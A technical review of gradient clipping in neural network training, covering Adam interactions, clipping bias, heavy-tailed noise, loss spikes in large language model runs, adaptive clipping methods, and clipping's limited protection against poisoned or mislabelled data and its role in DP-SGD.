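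*AdvFD* (2026), a paper on image generation, shows that K steps of Adam with clipping and no weight decay move the weights by at most KηC/ε, where η is the learning rate and C is the clipping threshold. This bound is too loose to be useful. With η = 0.001, C = 1 and the default ε of 10⁻⁸, it allows a single step of length 100,000.

Clipping can still help Adam when a gradient suddenly grows. *CreditFilter* (2026) gives a formula for the size of a weight's update when its gradient has been constant and then becomes k times as large. For k = 100 and Adam's default settings, the first update is 3.3 times its normal size. If the gradient stays at the new level, updates peak at about 6.6 times normal on the twelfth step, because Adam's running average of the gradient adjusts faster than its running average of the squared gradient.

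A one-step spike in the gradient causes a large update and then makes later updates too small. If the gradient is 100 times its usual size for one step and then returns to normal, v rises to about 11 times its usual value. A hundred steps later, m is back to normal but v is still high, so updates are about a third of their normal size. They are still less than half after 1,000 steps. Clipping the spike to the usual gradient size would prevent both the large update and the long slowdown.

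However, some harmful updates have gradients of normal size. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) describes collapses in networks that learn to represent images without labels. The collapses began with an update whose gradient norm was normal. A suitable clipping threshold was also hard to choose, because the scale of the loss differed by a factor of 30 between datasets.

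That paper's remedy is to clip the Adam update whenever its length exceeds twice the median of recent updates. In normal training, the 99th percentile of the update's length was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the median, compared with 4.5 to 33 times for the gradient norm. During a collapse, updates reached 12 to 20 times the median, so they were easy to detect. The same setting prevented collapse on two datasets whose best gradient-clipping thresholds differed by a factor of 10.

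*Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) also limits the update, but by clipping its singular values. The method improved the validation loss of language models with AdamW and several other optimisers. It also led to smaller weights, and the paper's analysis shows that clipping the update this way acts as a form of weight regularisation. Ordinary gradient clipping has no such effect in the logistic regression example, because it never changes the gradient there.

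### Why clipping can speed up training

A fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the most sharply curved region of the loss that training passes through. Under the standard assumption that the curvature never exceeds some constant L, the learning rate can be about 1/L. If the loss is sharply curved only early in training, this rate is needlessly low for the rest.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, measured curvature while training neural networks and found that it tended to rise with the gradient norm, especially in a language model. They replaced the constant limit with

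curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁‖g‖,

where L₀ and L₁ are constants. Under this condition, a long gradient is a warning that the surface may curve sharply, so it makes sense to take a shorter step relative to the gradient.

The function x⁴ satisfies the condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1, although its curvature, 12x², has no upper limit. Starting from x = 10, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate is above 0.005. With a rate of 0.004, it takes about 7,900 steps to bring the gradient below 0.001. Clipping the gradient to a length of 1 allows a rate of 0.1 and reaches the same threshold in about 400 steps. The first 94 steps each have the maximum length of 0.1, after which the gradient is shorter than 1 and is no longer clipped.

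Zhang and colleagues proved that this advantage can be arbitrarily large. Let M be the largest gradient norm among points where the loss is no higher than at the start. In the worst case, the number of steps fixed-rate descent needs grows almost in proportion to M, while their upper bound on the steps for clipped descent does not depend on M. The benefit is therefore greatest when training starts in a steep region.

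Normalised gradient descent gives a similar speed-up to clipping. It divides every gradient by its length plus a constant, and with matching settings its effective learning rate is always within a factor of two of clipping's. The same guarantees therefore apply to both, up to a constant factor.

If each gradient is exact, clipping never changes its direction, but it can still slow training when the learning rate is already low enough for unclipped descent to converge. Koloskova and colleagues show that this slowdown is small for general smooth losses when the clipping threshold C is larger than the gradient norm at which training is meant to stop, because most steps then use unclipped gradients.

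### Clipping bias

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a sample of the data, and clipping can bias the estimate. Suppose three examples have gradients of −1, −1 and 2 at the best value of a single weight. Their average is zero, so ordinary gradient descent stays there on average. Per-example clipping at 1 changes the gradients to −1, −1 and 1, which average −1/3. Since gradient descent subtracts the gradient, training now increases the weight, moving it away from the optimum.

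Clipping each example's gradient before averaging can change the solution that training reaches. Suppose the loss for each example is half the squared distance between the weight and a target, and the targets are 1, 1 and −2. Without clipping, the optimum is their mean, 0. With a clipping threshold C of up to 2, the average clipped gradient is zero when the weight is 1 − C/2, so a threshold of 1 moves the solution to 0.5. As C approaches zero, the solution approaches 1, the median of the targets. At C = 2 the bias disappears, because none of the gradients at the optimum is longer than 2.

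Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give a similar example and another in which training stalls. In the second, the targets are −3 and 3 and the threshold is 1, so the clipped gradients cancel at every point between −2 and 2. Training can stop anywhere in that range, even though the only optimum is 0.

They also prove that clipping keeps the average update pointing downhill if the gradient noise is symmetric, meaning that an error in one direction is as likely as the same error in the opposite direction. The strength of this guarantee depends on how often the noise is smaller than C/4. In the stalled example, the noise is symmetric but always has magnitude 3, so the guaranteed progress is zero.

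Chen and colleagues found that the gradients on two real datasets were asymmetric at the start of training but soon became roughly symmetric. This may explain why per-example clipping often works well even with a low threshold. They also show that adding random noise before clipping reduces the bias from clipping when gradients are asymmetric, though it makes each update less precise.

Koloskova and colleagues measured the worst-case bias without assuming symmetry. If σ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise, clipped training can bring the true gradient norm down only to the order of

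min(σ, σ²/C).

Neither a lower learning rate nor more steps can remove this error in the worst case. Once C is well above σ, doubling C halves the error. If the noise has a maximum size, as in the three-target example, a high enough threshold eliminates the bias.

A larger batch reduces the bias from global clipping because averaging reduces the noise before the gradient is clipped. Per-example clipping acts before the averaging, and in Koloskova and colleagues' result for this form, the bias term does not depend on the batch size.

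### Heavy-tailed noise

Clipping may be worth the bias it introduces when extreme gradients are common. Theorists call noise heavy-tailed if very large values are so frequent that the variance may be infinite. They usually assume only that the noise's length raised to some power p, with p between 1 and 2, has a finite average. Lower values of p allow more extreme noise, and p = 2 is the ordinary case of finite variance.

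For clipped training on general smooth losses, the squared gradient norm falls in proportion to

K^(−(2p−2)/(3p−2))

after K steps. Yukhimchuk and colleagues proved this rate for spectral clipping, and earlier work had shown that it is the best possible for ordinary clipping under similar assumptions. Reducing the squared norm by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many steps if p = 2, and about 316 times as many if p = 1.5. Another of their results suggests that clipping has no advantage when p = 2, since the best bound then comes from not clipping at all.

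The threshold in this theory grows with the planned number of steps, which limits the bias, but in practice engineers usually keep it constant. *Weak-Lᵅ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) studies convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, and shows that training with prescribed clipping levels reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. It also proves that, for noise whose size doesn't depend on the gradient, no analysis can shrink this neighbourhood by more than a constant factor. In *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues prove a similar kind of convergence for DP-SGD with a fixed threshold, including for non-convex problems.

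Clipping also makes bad runs less likely. A guarantee about the average run allows a few runs to fail badly, so many recent papers prove results that hold with high probability. In *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed*, Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues (2024) showed that Adam and AdaGrad, a related optimiser, can have poor high-probability convergence under heavy-tailed noise. They proved much better guarantees with clipping, but for simplified versions of these optimisers that use one scale for all the weights instead of one for each.

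Clipping may not be necessary for convergence under heavy-tailed noise, since normalised gradient descent also converges. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes recent proofs that even plain stochastic gradient descent can converge at the best possible rate, under a stronger assumption that limits the whole gradient and not just its noise.

### Per-example clipping as a training method

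Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, use per-example clipping to improve training rather than privacy. Their theory sets the threshold for the k-th example in a batch to σk^(1/p), where σ now measures the size of the gradients themselves. With n examples, the expected squared error of the clipped average is at most

8σ²·n^(−2(p−1)/p).

For p = 1.5, a batch 1,000 times as large makes this limit 100 times smaller. The ordinary average has no such guarantee, because its expected squared error can be infinite. Nobile and Grohs use the result to prove the best possible convergence rate on average, and nearly the same rate with high probability. Longer runs need larger batches to reach that rate.

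They tested the method by training AlexNet on CIFAR-100 with a constant threshold for all examples. All three methods in the table used momentum.

| Clipping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 58.0% | 119 minutes |
| Global | 81.2% | 58.8% | 122 minutes |
| Per-example | 88.9% | 64.6% | 162 minutes |

After 119 minutes, per-example clipping still had the highest accuracy on validation images, at 64.4%, compared with 58.9% for each of the other methods. Global clipping made little difference because it shortened only about 0.13% of the gradients, and other thresholds did not improve its accuracy. Nobile and Grohs suggest that a few examples had very large gradients, which per-example clipping shortened before averaging.

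The advantage did not carry over to a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, where the extra computation outweighed the gains. To save memory, engineers training large models often process a batch in several parts, then add up the gradients before updating the weights. They normally clip only the total. Nobile and Grohs instead clipped the gradient of each part, which contained eight text sequences. This added almost no computation and lowered the final validation loss at all three learning rates tested, though by less than 0.01 each time.

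The GPT-2 experiment used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor would have had almost no effect. Clipping each part separately also changes how much each part contributes to the total, which the rescaling does not undo.

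## Does clipping prevent loss spikes in large training runs?

Clipping makes loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) rarer but does not prevent them. In a controlled test on a language model with about one billion weights, clipping reduced the number of spikes from 12 to 6. A 2026 run with 375 billion weights used clipping throughout and still had 267 spike episodes in the first of its two phases. Clipping thresholds that adapt to recent gradients eliminated spikes in several smaller tests. Clipping does not stop other failures that build up over thousands of ordinary-sized updates, because it only limits the size of single steps.

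### Spikes despite clipping

The best-known early case is PaLM, a 2022 Google language model with 540 billion weights. Its training clipped gradients at a fixed threshold, but the loss still spiked more than 20 times. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025) report in *ZClip* that the PaLM team responded each time by returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and skipping several hundred batches. Dealing with spikes in another model, with 65 billion weights, took 30 extra days and 129 megawatt-hours of electricity.

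*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, with gradient norms clipped at 1.0. After the first 1,300 steps, clipping shortened only 0.16% of the gradients, always in isolated steps followed by an immediate recovery. A second rule skipped five weight updates whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5. Two batches in about 81,000 steps triggered it, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88. The team attributes these events to unusual batches, such as text with few distinct tokens.

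The median gradient norm in that run was 0.128, so a typical gradient could grow almost eightfold before clipping had any effect. The run had no comparison without clipping, so its smooth training curve does not show how much clipping contributed.

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open language models, was far less stable. It has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion for each token. The K2 team trained all six models with AdamW and clipping at 1.0, and counted a spike episode whenever the loss rose above its running median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint more than 250 steps back.

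| Model | Training steps | Spike episodes | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 67 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 226 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 509 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 105 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 33 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 267 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 109 | 11 |

Of the 267 episodes in phase 1, 184 happened during training that the team later discarded, so only 83 are part of the final model's training history. The total also overstates the number of separate problems, because a spike that recurs when the run repeats the same steps is counted again.

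Half of the phase 1 episodes on the retained path lasted four steps or fewer. Some of the discarded episodes were much worse. In one, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run then resumed from a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike, and the loss stayed normal over the same range of steps.

Clipping acted on 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. The gradient norm predicted almost nothing about spikes in advance. A rise of one standard deviation in its logarithm over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds that a spike would begin, but the norm 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable predictive value. The K2 team does not treat the late rise as a real warning, since it may already be part of the spike. Clipping may therefore act only after a spike has begun.

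### Batches and weights together

According to Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints and the spikes did not reappear, so bad data alone does not explain them. The team suspected rare combinations of a particular batch and a particular optimiser state.

The *K2-Horizon* log supports this idea, although some of its spikes recurred on replay. In one case, at around step 199,555, the loss rose to about 18, some 20 times its normal level, and training restarted from step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that got as far as step 199,538 spiked there or within the next four steps. A new run from step 196,000 then passed the same point without a spike. If the data order was unchanged, the same batches caused a spike with one set of weights but not with a slightly different one.

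More spikes followed over the next thousand steps. The run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the spikes.

Comparing the models supports the same conclusion. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on identical batches with the same clipping threshold, but the smaller one had almost five times as many episodes. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models were also trained on the same batches as each other, and the smaller one had 226 episodes while the larger had 33.

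Tiny numerical differences can determine whether a spike occurs. In *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) resumed a run that had spiked, using the same data and random seed, and the spike did not recur. Their attention software produces slightly different gradients each time it runs, which was enough to prevent the spike. They could also provoke spikes under global clipping by making Adam average the squared gradient over more steps, by reducing its constant ε, or by computing one of the normalisation steps at lower precision.

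Skipping the batch that triggers a loss spike may only delay the next one. When Chen and colleagues did this in small models and restored the optimiser's earlier state, new spikes soon followed. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well.

### Training with and without clipping

In the clearest controlled test, Kumar and colleagues trained a model with about one billion weights on 50 billion tokens, at a learning rate of 0.001. Clipping at 1.0 reduced the number of loss spikes from 12 to 6 and the final test loss from 2.90 to 2.33. It also raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, from 31% to 43%.

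The benefit was probably large because this learning rate was high, at twice the rate that gave the model its lowest training loss with fixed clipping.

Clipping made less difference when Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *GradientStabilizer*) trained models with 350 million weights on 6.6 billion tokens. In 16-bit training, clipping at 1.0 lowered perplexity by about 1%. In training that simulated 4-bit arithmetic, the same clipping lowered perplexity by 6% with AdamW but raised it by 3% with Adam.

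A fixed threshold can become too loose as training proceeds, because gradients usually shrink. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the average norm is 0.8 early in training and 0.2 later. A threshold of 1.0 shortens an early gradient of 1.2, which is 1.5 times the average, but leaves a later one of 0.9 unchanged, although it is 4.5 times the average. A lower fixed threshold would shorten the later gradient, but also most of the early ones.

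### Thresholds that follow the gradient

Several newer methods compare each gradient with recent ones instead of with a constant.

ZClip tracks the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gradient norm. If a gradient's norm is z standard deviations above the mean and z exceeds 2.5, ZClip changes its length to

μ + (2.5²/z)·σ.

If the running mean of the gradient length is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.04, a gradient of length 0.9 has z = 17.5, and ZClip shortens it to about 0.21. The more extreme the gradient, the closer its new length is to the mean. ZClip updates its running statistics with the shortened length so one spike does not loosen the threshold for the next.

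AdaGC is a kind of per-layer clipping that gives each weight matrix or vector its own threshold. The threshold is set slightly above the running average of that layer's clipped gradient norms. Wang and colleagues tested multiples of that average between 1.03 and 1.05, so AdaGC clips much more readily than a typical fixed threshold would. For the first 100 steps, when gradients are large and falling quickly, it uses ordinary global clipping.

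AdaGC's threshold rises slowly because the average includes only clipped norms. With a multiple of 1.04 and a weight of 1% on the newest step, the threshold can grow by at most 0.04% per step. If a layer's gradients doubled permanently, AdaGC would keep clipping them for about 1,600 steps.

*AGGC* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) groups the weight matrices by function, so that all the matrices that compute attention queries, for example, share one threshold. It also lengthens gradients that fall below a lower limit. Both limits are multiples of the group's running average, and they change on a schedule that allows more variation early in training. AGGC often improved benchmark scores in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The tests did not include pretraining, so there is no direct evidence that it prevents loss spikes in large pretraining runs.

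GradientStabilizer has no threshold. It keeps the direction of every gradient and replaces its length with

(running average of the norm)/√(running average of the squared norm).

If the norm is steady, this ratio is about 1. Huang and colleagues prove that it has a fixed maximum, however large the spike. With their settings, this bound is about 15.8, which is loose. If the norm has been steady and one gradient is suddenly 10 times as long, its new length is about 4.4 times normal. For a gradient 100 times as long, the new length is about 12 times normal. After the larger spike, the average squared norm stays high, so the gradients soon drop to about a third of their usual length and recover slowly, as Adam's updates do after a spike.

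CAST adapts spectral clipping, which limits the singular values of a layer's gradient matrix. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, describe three steps:

1. Divide each entry of the gradient matrix by its typical size, which CAST estimates from AdamW's running averages for that row and column.
2. Replace each singular value s with s/√(1 + (s/τ)²). The threshold τ is 1.3 times the running average of the largest singular value after earlier clipping.
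3. Multiply the entries by their typical sizes again and pass the result to AdamW.

The formula in step 2 leaves small singular values almost unchanged and keeps large ones below τ. A singular value of 0.1τ shrinks by about 0.5%, and one of 10τ falls to 0.995τ. For some parts of the network, including the word embeddings, CAST uses a threshold on the gradient norm instead, as AdaGC does.

### How the adaptive methods compare

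In the billion-weight test, ZClip eliminated all the spikes and reached a test loss of 2.18, compared with 2.33 for fixed clipping. AutoClip, an older method that sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of all earlier gradient norms, also had no spikes and reached 2.20.

The main advantage of ZClip was that it allowed a higher learning rate. The table shows the training loss at several rates.

| Learning rate | Fixed threshold of 1.0 | ZClip |
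|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 0.0005 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 |

At a learning rate of 0.003, training failed with the fixed clipping threshold, while ZClip achieved its best result. At 0.005, the gradients stayed so large that both methods clipped continuously, and both runs diverged.

Wang and colleagues measured stability with a spike score, the percentage of steps at which the loss is at least ten standard deviations from its average over the previous 1,000 steps. With AdaGC, the score was zero for three language models, the largest with 10 billion weights. Benchmark accuracy was 1.3% to 2.5% higher than with global clipping. The longest of these runs used one trillion tokens, about a seventh as many as the first phase of the 375-billion-weight K2-Horizon run.

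Li and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison, testing CAST against nine other ways of processing gradients. They trained a model with 19 billion weights on 84 billion tokens, once with each method. In this table, a gradient spike is a step at which the gradient norm before clipping is more than twice its median over the previous 100 steps. AGC limits each unit's gradient in proportion to the size of its weights.

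| Method | Validation loss | Gradient spikes | Largest gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 1.874 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AGC | 1.886 | 52 | 3.9 |
| Spectral clipping, fixed threshold | 1.886 | 22 | 1.2 |
| AdaGC | 1.887 | 6 | 1.1 |
| ZClip | 1.894 | 75 | 919 |
| Global clipping at a fixed threshold | 1.896 | 38 | 15.2 |
| GradientStabilizer | 1.903 | 31 | 4.2 |

ZClip was only slightly better than a fixed threshold here and had about twice as many gradient spikes. GradientStabilizer did worse than a fixed threshold, although it had performed best in the paper that introduced it. In that paper, the 350-million-parameter model trained with AdamW in 16-bit precision reached a perplexity of 17.80 with GradientStabilizer, 18.89 with ZClip and 18.98 with fixed clipping.

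Each of these teams found that its own method did best, and their tests differ in model size, learning rate and definition of a spike. The CAST comparison used only one run per method, so its small gaps may be partly chance. The evidence favours adapting the threshold over keeping it fixed, but it does not clearly show which method is best.

Runs with fewer gradient spikes also did not always reach a lower loss. AGC had 52 spikes and the second-lowest loss, while a variant of CAST with a fixed threshold had only 6 spikes and the highest loss of all the runs, 1.922. The variant clipped every eligible matrix at every step near the end of training, which may have slowed learning. Each step of CAST itself took about 2% longer than with fixed spectral clipping, and CAST matched AdaGC's final training loss in 7% fewer steps.

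Adaptive clipping can also worsen results in other fields. Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, trained a transformer to predict airflow over aircraft wings. They kept a fixed clipping threshold of 1 because a threshold based on a running average performed worse.

### Slow drift and rounding error

Some runs look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate without recovering. Chen and colleagues call these failures time-bomb spikes. They reproduced the spikes in small language models trained with gradients clipped at 1, and traced them to rounding error in the last layer.

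The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The average score could therefore drift to any value without consequences if computers calculated exactly.

Adam causes such a drift. For each example, the gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct answer. Its entries sum to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the last layer's weights over all tokens. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, so the updates no longer sum to zero. For example, the entries −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 sum to zero, but if their typical sizes are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, Adam turns them into −0.5, 1 and 1, which sum to 1.5.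 Each such update moves the average in the same direction.

Clipping cannot correct this imbalance, which can arise even when no individual gradient is large. Clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, so the entries still sum to zero, and the imbalance appears only when Adam rescales them.

The drift becomes harmful when the scores are too large for the number format to distinguish small differences between them. Most large models calculate in BF16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.9 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. If both scores drift up by 300, the exact probabilities stay the same. But BF16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so 300.9 and 300 both become 300, and each token gets a probability of 0.5.

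To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues varied only the precision of the last layer in models with 28 million weights. Runs that used 16 bits for everything in the last layer failed first. Runs that stored the weights in 32 bits but calculated in 16 failed later. With 32-bit calculation, all five runs stayed stable, even though their scores also grew. In both 16-bit settings, the rounding error increased by orders of magnitude before the loss rose.

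Using gradient descent with momentum for the last layer also prevented the failure. This optimiser does not rescale weights individually, so it preserves the zero sum. In models with 404 million weights, training with it stayed stable even at the highest learning rate tested for the rest of the network, at which every version that used AdamW for the last layer failed.

These experiments used small models and deliberately high learning rates. The peak rate in the precision test was 0.1, about 700 times the rate for the largest K2-Horizon model. Weight decay, which delays the failure, was also absent. Rounding in the last layer has been shown to cause some collapses, but nobody has shown that it caused the spikes in PaLM or K2-Horizon.

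Donaghy and colleagues encountered two other slow failures while developing OPEN-1B, which trains with 8-bit weights. In the first, the spacing between the 8-bit levels was a trainable number. Its gradients were small but consistent, so AdamW steadily increased the spacing until it exceeded the range of the weights. The gradient norm in the first part of the network then grew above 1,000. Recalculating the spacing from the weights at every step solved the problem and made training about 2% slower.

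In the second case, an error in the 8-bit attention code set the query gradients to zero. A multiplier elsewhere in the attention layers grew to compensate, and the gradient norm began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The team corrected the code and removed the multiplier. In both cases, the remedy was to find the drifting quantity, which a limit on the gradient norm does not identify.

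### Remedies other than clipping

**Z-loss**, which the PaLM team introduced, keeps the output scores from drifting. It adds

λ·(log Z)², where Z is the sum of e^score over all tokens,

to the training loss, usually with λ = 0.0001. In the example with two tokens, the penalty is 0.00015 at the original scores and about 9 after both have risen by 300. Since a shift in all the scores no longer leaves the loss unchanged, training has a reason to reverse it.

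Another method, μ-centring, subtracts the average output vector from the last layer's weights after every update. Both methods kept the rounding error low and prevented time-bomb spikes in the 28-million-weight models. They add little computation, whereas calculating the last layer in 32 bits is slow because that layer has one of the network's largest matrix multiplications.

**Query-key normalisation** addresses a similar problem in the attention layers. Attention takes the dot products of a query vector from one token with key vectors from others, and these can grow during training until nearly all the attention goes to one token. Normalisation first rescales every query and key to a fixed length. In OPEN-1B, each normalised vector has 128 entries with a root mean square of 1, so with the usual scaling of the dot products, no attention score can exceed √128 ≈ 11.3. But OPEN-1B, like many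 models, then multiplies the normalised vectors by a trainable factor, which removes this limit. This factor is the multiplier that grew during training.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a large language model released in 2025, with a method that limits attention scores by rescaling the weights that produce them. If the largest score in an attention head exceeds a set limit after an update, the method shrinks that head's query and key weights. For example, if the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400, halving both sets of weights brings the score down to 100.

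Lower learning rates may help too. In *K2-Horizon*, the smallest model's learning rate fell throughout pretraining, and 91% of its spike episodes came in the first 40% of the run. The other models stayed at their peak rate, and only 43% to 67% of their episodes came that early. In a later stage of training, mostly at lower rates, the largest model had 12 episodes in 57,000 steps on the retained path. The data and sequence length also changed at the start of that stage, so the learning rate may not be the only reason.

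## Does clipping limit the harm done by corrupted training data?

Clipping each example's gradient separately can limit the harm from corrupted training data if only a few examples are corrupted. Clipping the gradient of a whole batch, which is the usual practice, gives little protection. In one set of tests, per-example clipping reduced the success rate of attacks that used a single malicious example from 47% to 9%, but attacks that could use several examples still succeeded more than 94% of the time. Clipping also works poorly against wrong labels, because a mislabelled example can do harm with a gradient of ordinary size.

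### Clipping the batch or each example

As an earlier example showed, one extreme gradient can still set the direction of a step after batch clipping. A less extreme gradient can do so without triggering clipping. Suppose a batch contains 99 good examples, each with a gradient of 0.1 for some weight, and one corrupted example with a gradient of −50. The average gradient is −0.40, so clipping it at 1 changes nothing and the weight moves the wrong way. Clipping each example's gradient at 1 before averaging gives +0.089, which moves the weight the right way.

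This protection fails once there are enough bad examples. With 90 good examples and 10 bad ones clipped to −1, the average gradient is −0.01, and the weight moves the wrong way again. If good gradients have size a and bad ones have size C after clipping, the bad examples outweigh the good ones when they make up more than a/(a + C) of the batch, which is 9.1% here. Lowering C to 0.1 would raise that share to 50%. But on real data, a lower threshold also shortens many good gradients, which slows training and adds to the clipping bias.

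Per-example clipping works best when corrupted examples have unusually large gradients. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) found that they often do. The team added malicious examples, called poisons, to a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The poisons' gradients were larger than those of clean examples and pointed in different directions. The difference in size was greater when the team retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because the clean gradients had become small.

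Some poisoned examples train a network on a new pattern instead of contradicting what it has already learned. Their gradients were also larger than those of clean examples at first, but the difference shrank as the network learned the pattern, so clipping removed less of their influence.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label often produces a gradient that clipping would not change. In the logistic regression example from the first section, the parameter gradient has length 0.30 with the correct label and 0.82 with the wrong one, so clipping at 1 changes neither. Even if the model were certain of the correct answer, the wrong label's gradient would be no longer than the input, which has length 1.118.

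Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. As the model learns, the gradients of correctly labelled examples shrink towards zero, while those of mislabelled examples stay at the threshold. Each mislabelled example therefore still changes the weights more than a correctly labelled one does.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, proved that mislabelled data can ruin a classifier even when gradients are clipped. For a linear model trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to replacing the steep part of the loss with a straight line, so the loss on a mislabelled example still has no upper limit. They showed that for any threshold on the slope of the loss, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but if some labels are randomly flipped, the linear classifier with the lowest clipped loss does no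 better than guessing.

Their remedy clips a different derivative. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label in the training data. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to p has size 1/p, which becomes huge when the model strongly disagrees with the label. Capping that slope at τ gives the loss

−log p if p > 1/τ, and log τ + 1 − τp otherwise.

With τ = 10, the loss cannot exceed 3.3. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score is 0.999 under ordinary cross-entropy and only 0.01 under the new loss. Training therefore almost ignores labels to which the model gives very low probability. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains that the loss is nearly constant for such examples, which limits their gradients.

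Menon and colleagues proved that random label flips can do only limited damage under this loss, and then tested it on image classifiers. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images after training with different shares of random label noise.

| Training | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4% | 72.4% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Cross-entropy, batch gradient clipped at 0.1 | 88.3% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 44.2% |
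| Modified loss, τ = 2 | 91.6% | 88.6% | 83.6% | 72.2% |

Clipping helped slightly at the highest noise level and reduced accuracy at the others. The threshold of 0.1 was probably too low for these networks, since clipping also reduced accuracy without noise, from 66.6% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100.

The modified loss was less successful on CIFAR-100. With 60% noise it reached 18.5% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for cross-entropy and 29.9% for generalised cross-entropy, an older loss designed for noisy labels. Applying the same cap to the older loss raised its accuracy to 31.5%.

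The proof covers clipping each example's gradient separately, whereas the experiments clipped the gradients of whole batches. Menon and colleagues also note that their worst-case dataset is artificial and that nonlinear networks are unlikely to fail so completely. Real labelling mistakes may also be less random, since people confuse some classes more often than others.

### Whole batches of bad data

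If every example in a batch is corrupted, even per-example clipping leaves nothing useful in the average. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Reactive Optimizers* by replacing the data with random images and labels during four stretches of a ResNet-18's training on CIFAR-10. Optimisers with clipping lost 28 to 76 percentage points of test accuracy in each of the last two stretches.

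The team compared these optimisers with OPAL, a system in which an AI agent monitors training and rewrites the optimiser's code. Nobody told the agent about the corruption. OPAL lost 50 and 66 points in the first two stretches, about as many as the other methods. The agent responded by reducing the influence of high losses, then by clipping, and finally by holding back any batch whose loss was far above that of recent clean batches. After the agent adjusted this last rule, OPAL lost 12 points in the third stretch and none in the fourth.

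Skipping a batch worked better than clipping it because a clipped step still moves in the direction of the bad gradient. However, the skipping rule depends on a visible jump in the loss, which random images and labels cause but a few bad examples in an otherwise normal batch might not.

Bai and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with wrong labels on 10% of its training images. An ordinary AdamW run reached 73.5% test accuracy and memorised the wrong label of every mislabelled image. OPAL reached 78.6% and reproduced only 4% of the wrong labels. It did so by raising the learning rate and averaging the weights over the last part of training. Most of the gain in accuracy did not require an agent, since averaging the weights of the AdamW run gave 77.5%.

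### DP-SGD and differential privacy

Each step of DP-SGD, the privacy method that Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every example in the batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

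The constant σ is the noise multiplier. In the example at the start of this section, 100 good gradients add up to 10, and replacing one with a bad gradient clipped to −1 lowers the sum to 8.9. If σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a change of 1.1 is hard to distinguish from the noise. Without clipping, the bad gradient would change the sum by 50.1, which is too much to mistake for noise.

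Differential privacy makes this idea precise. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

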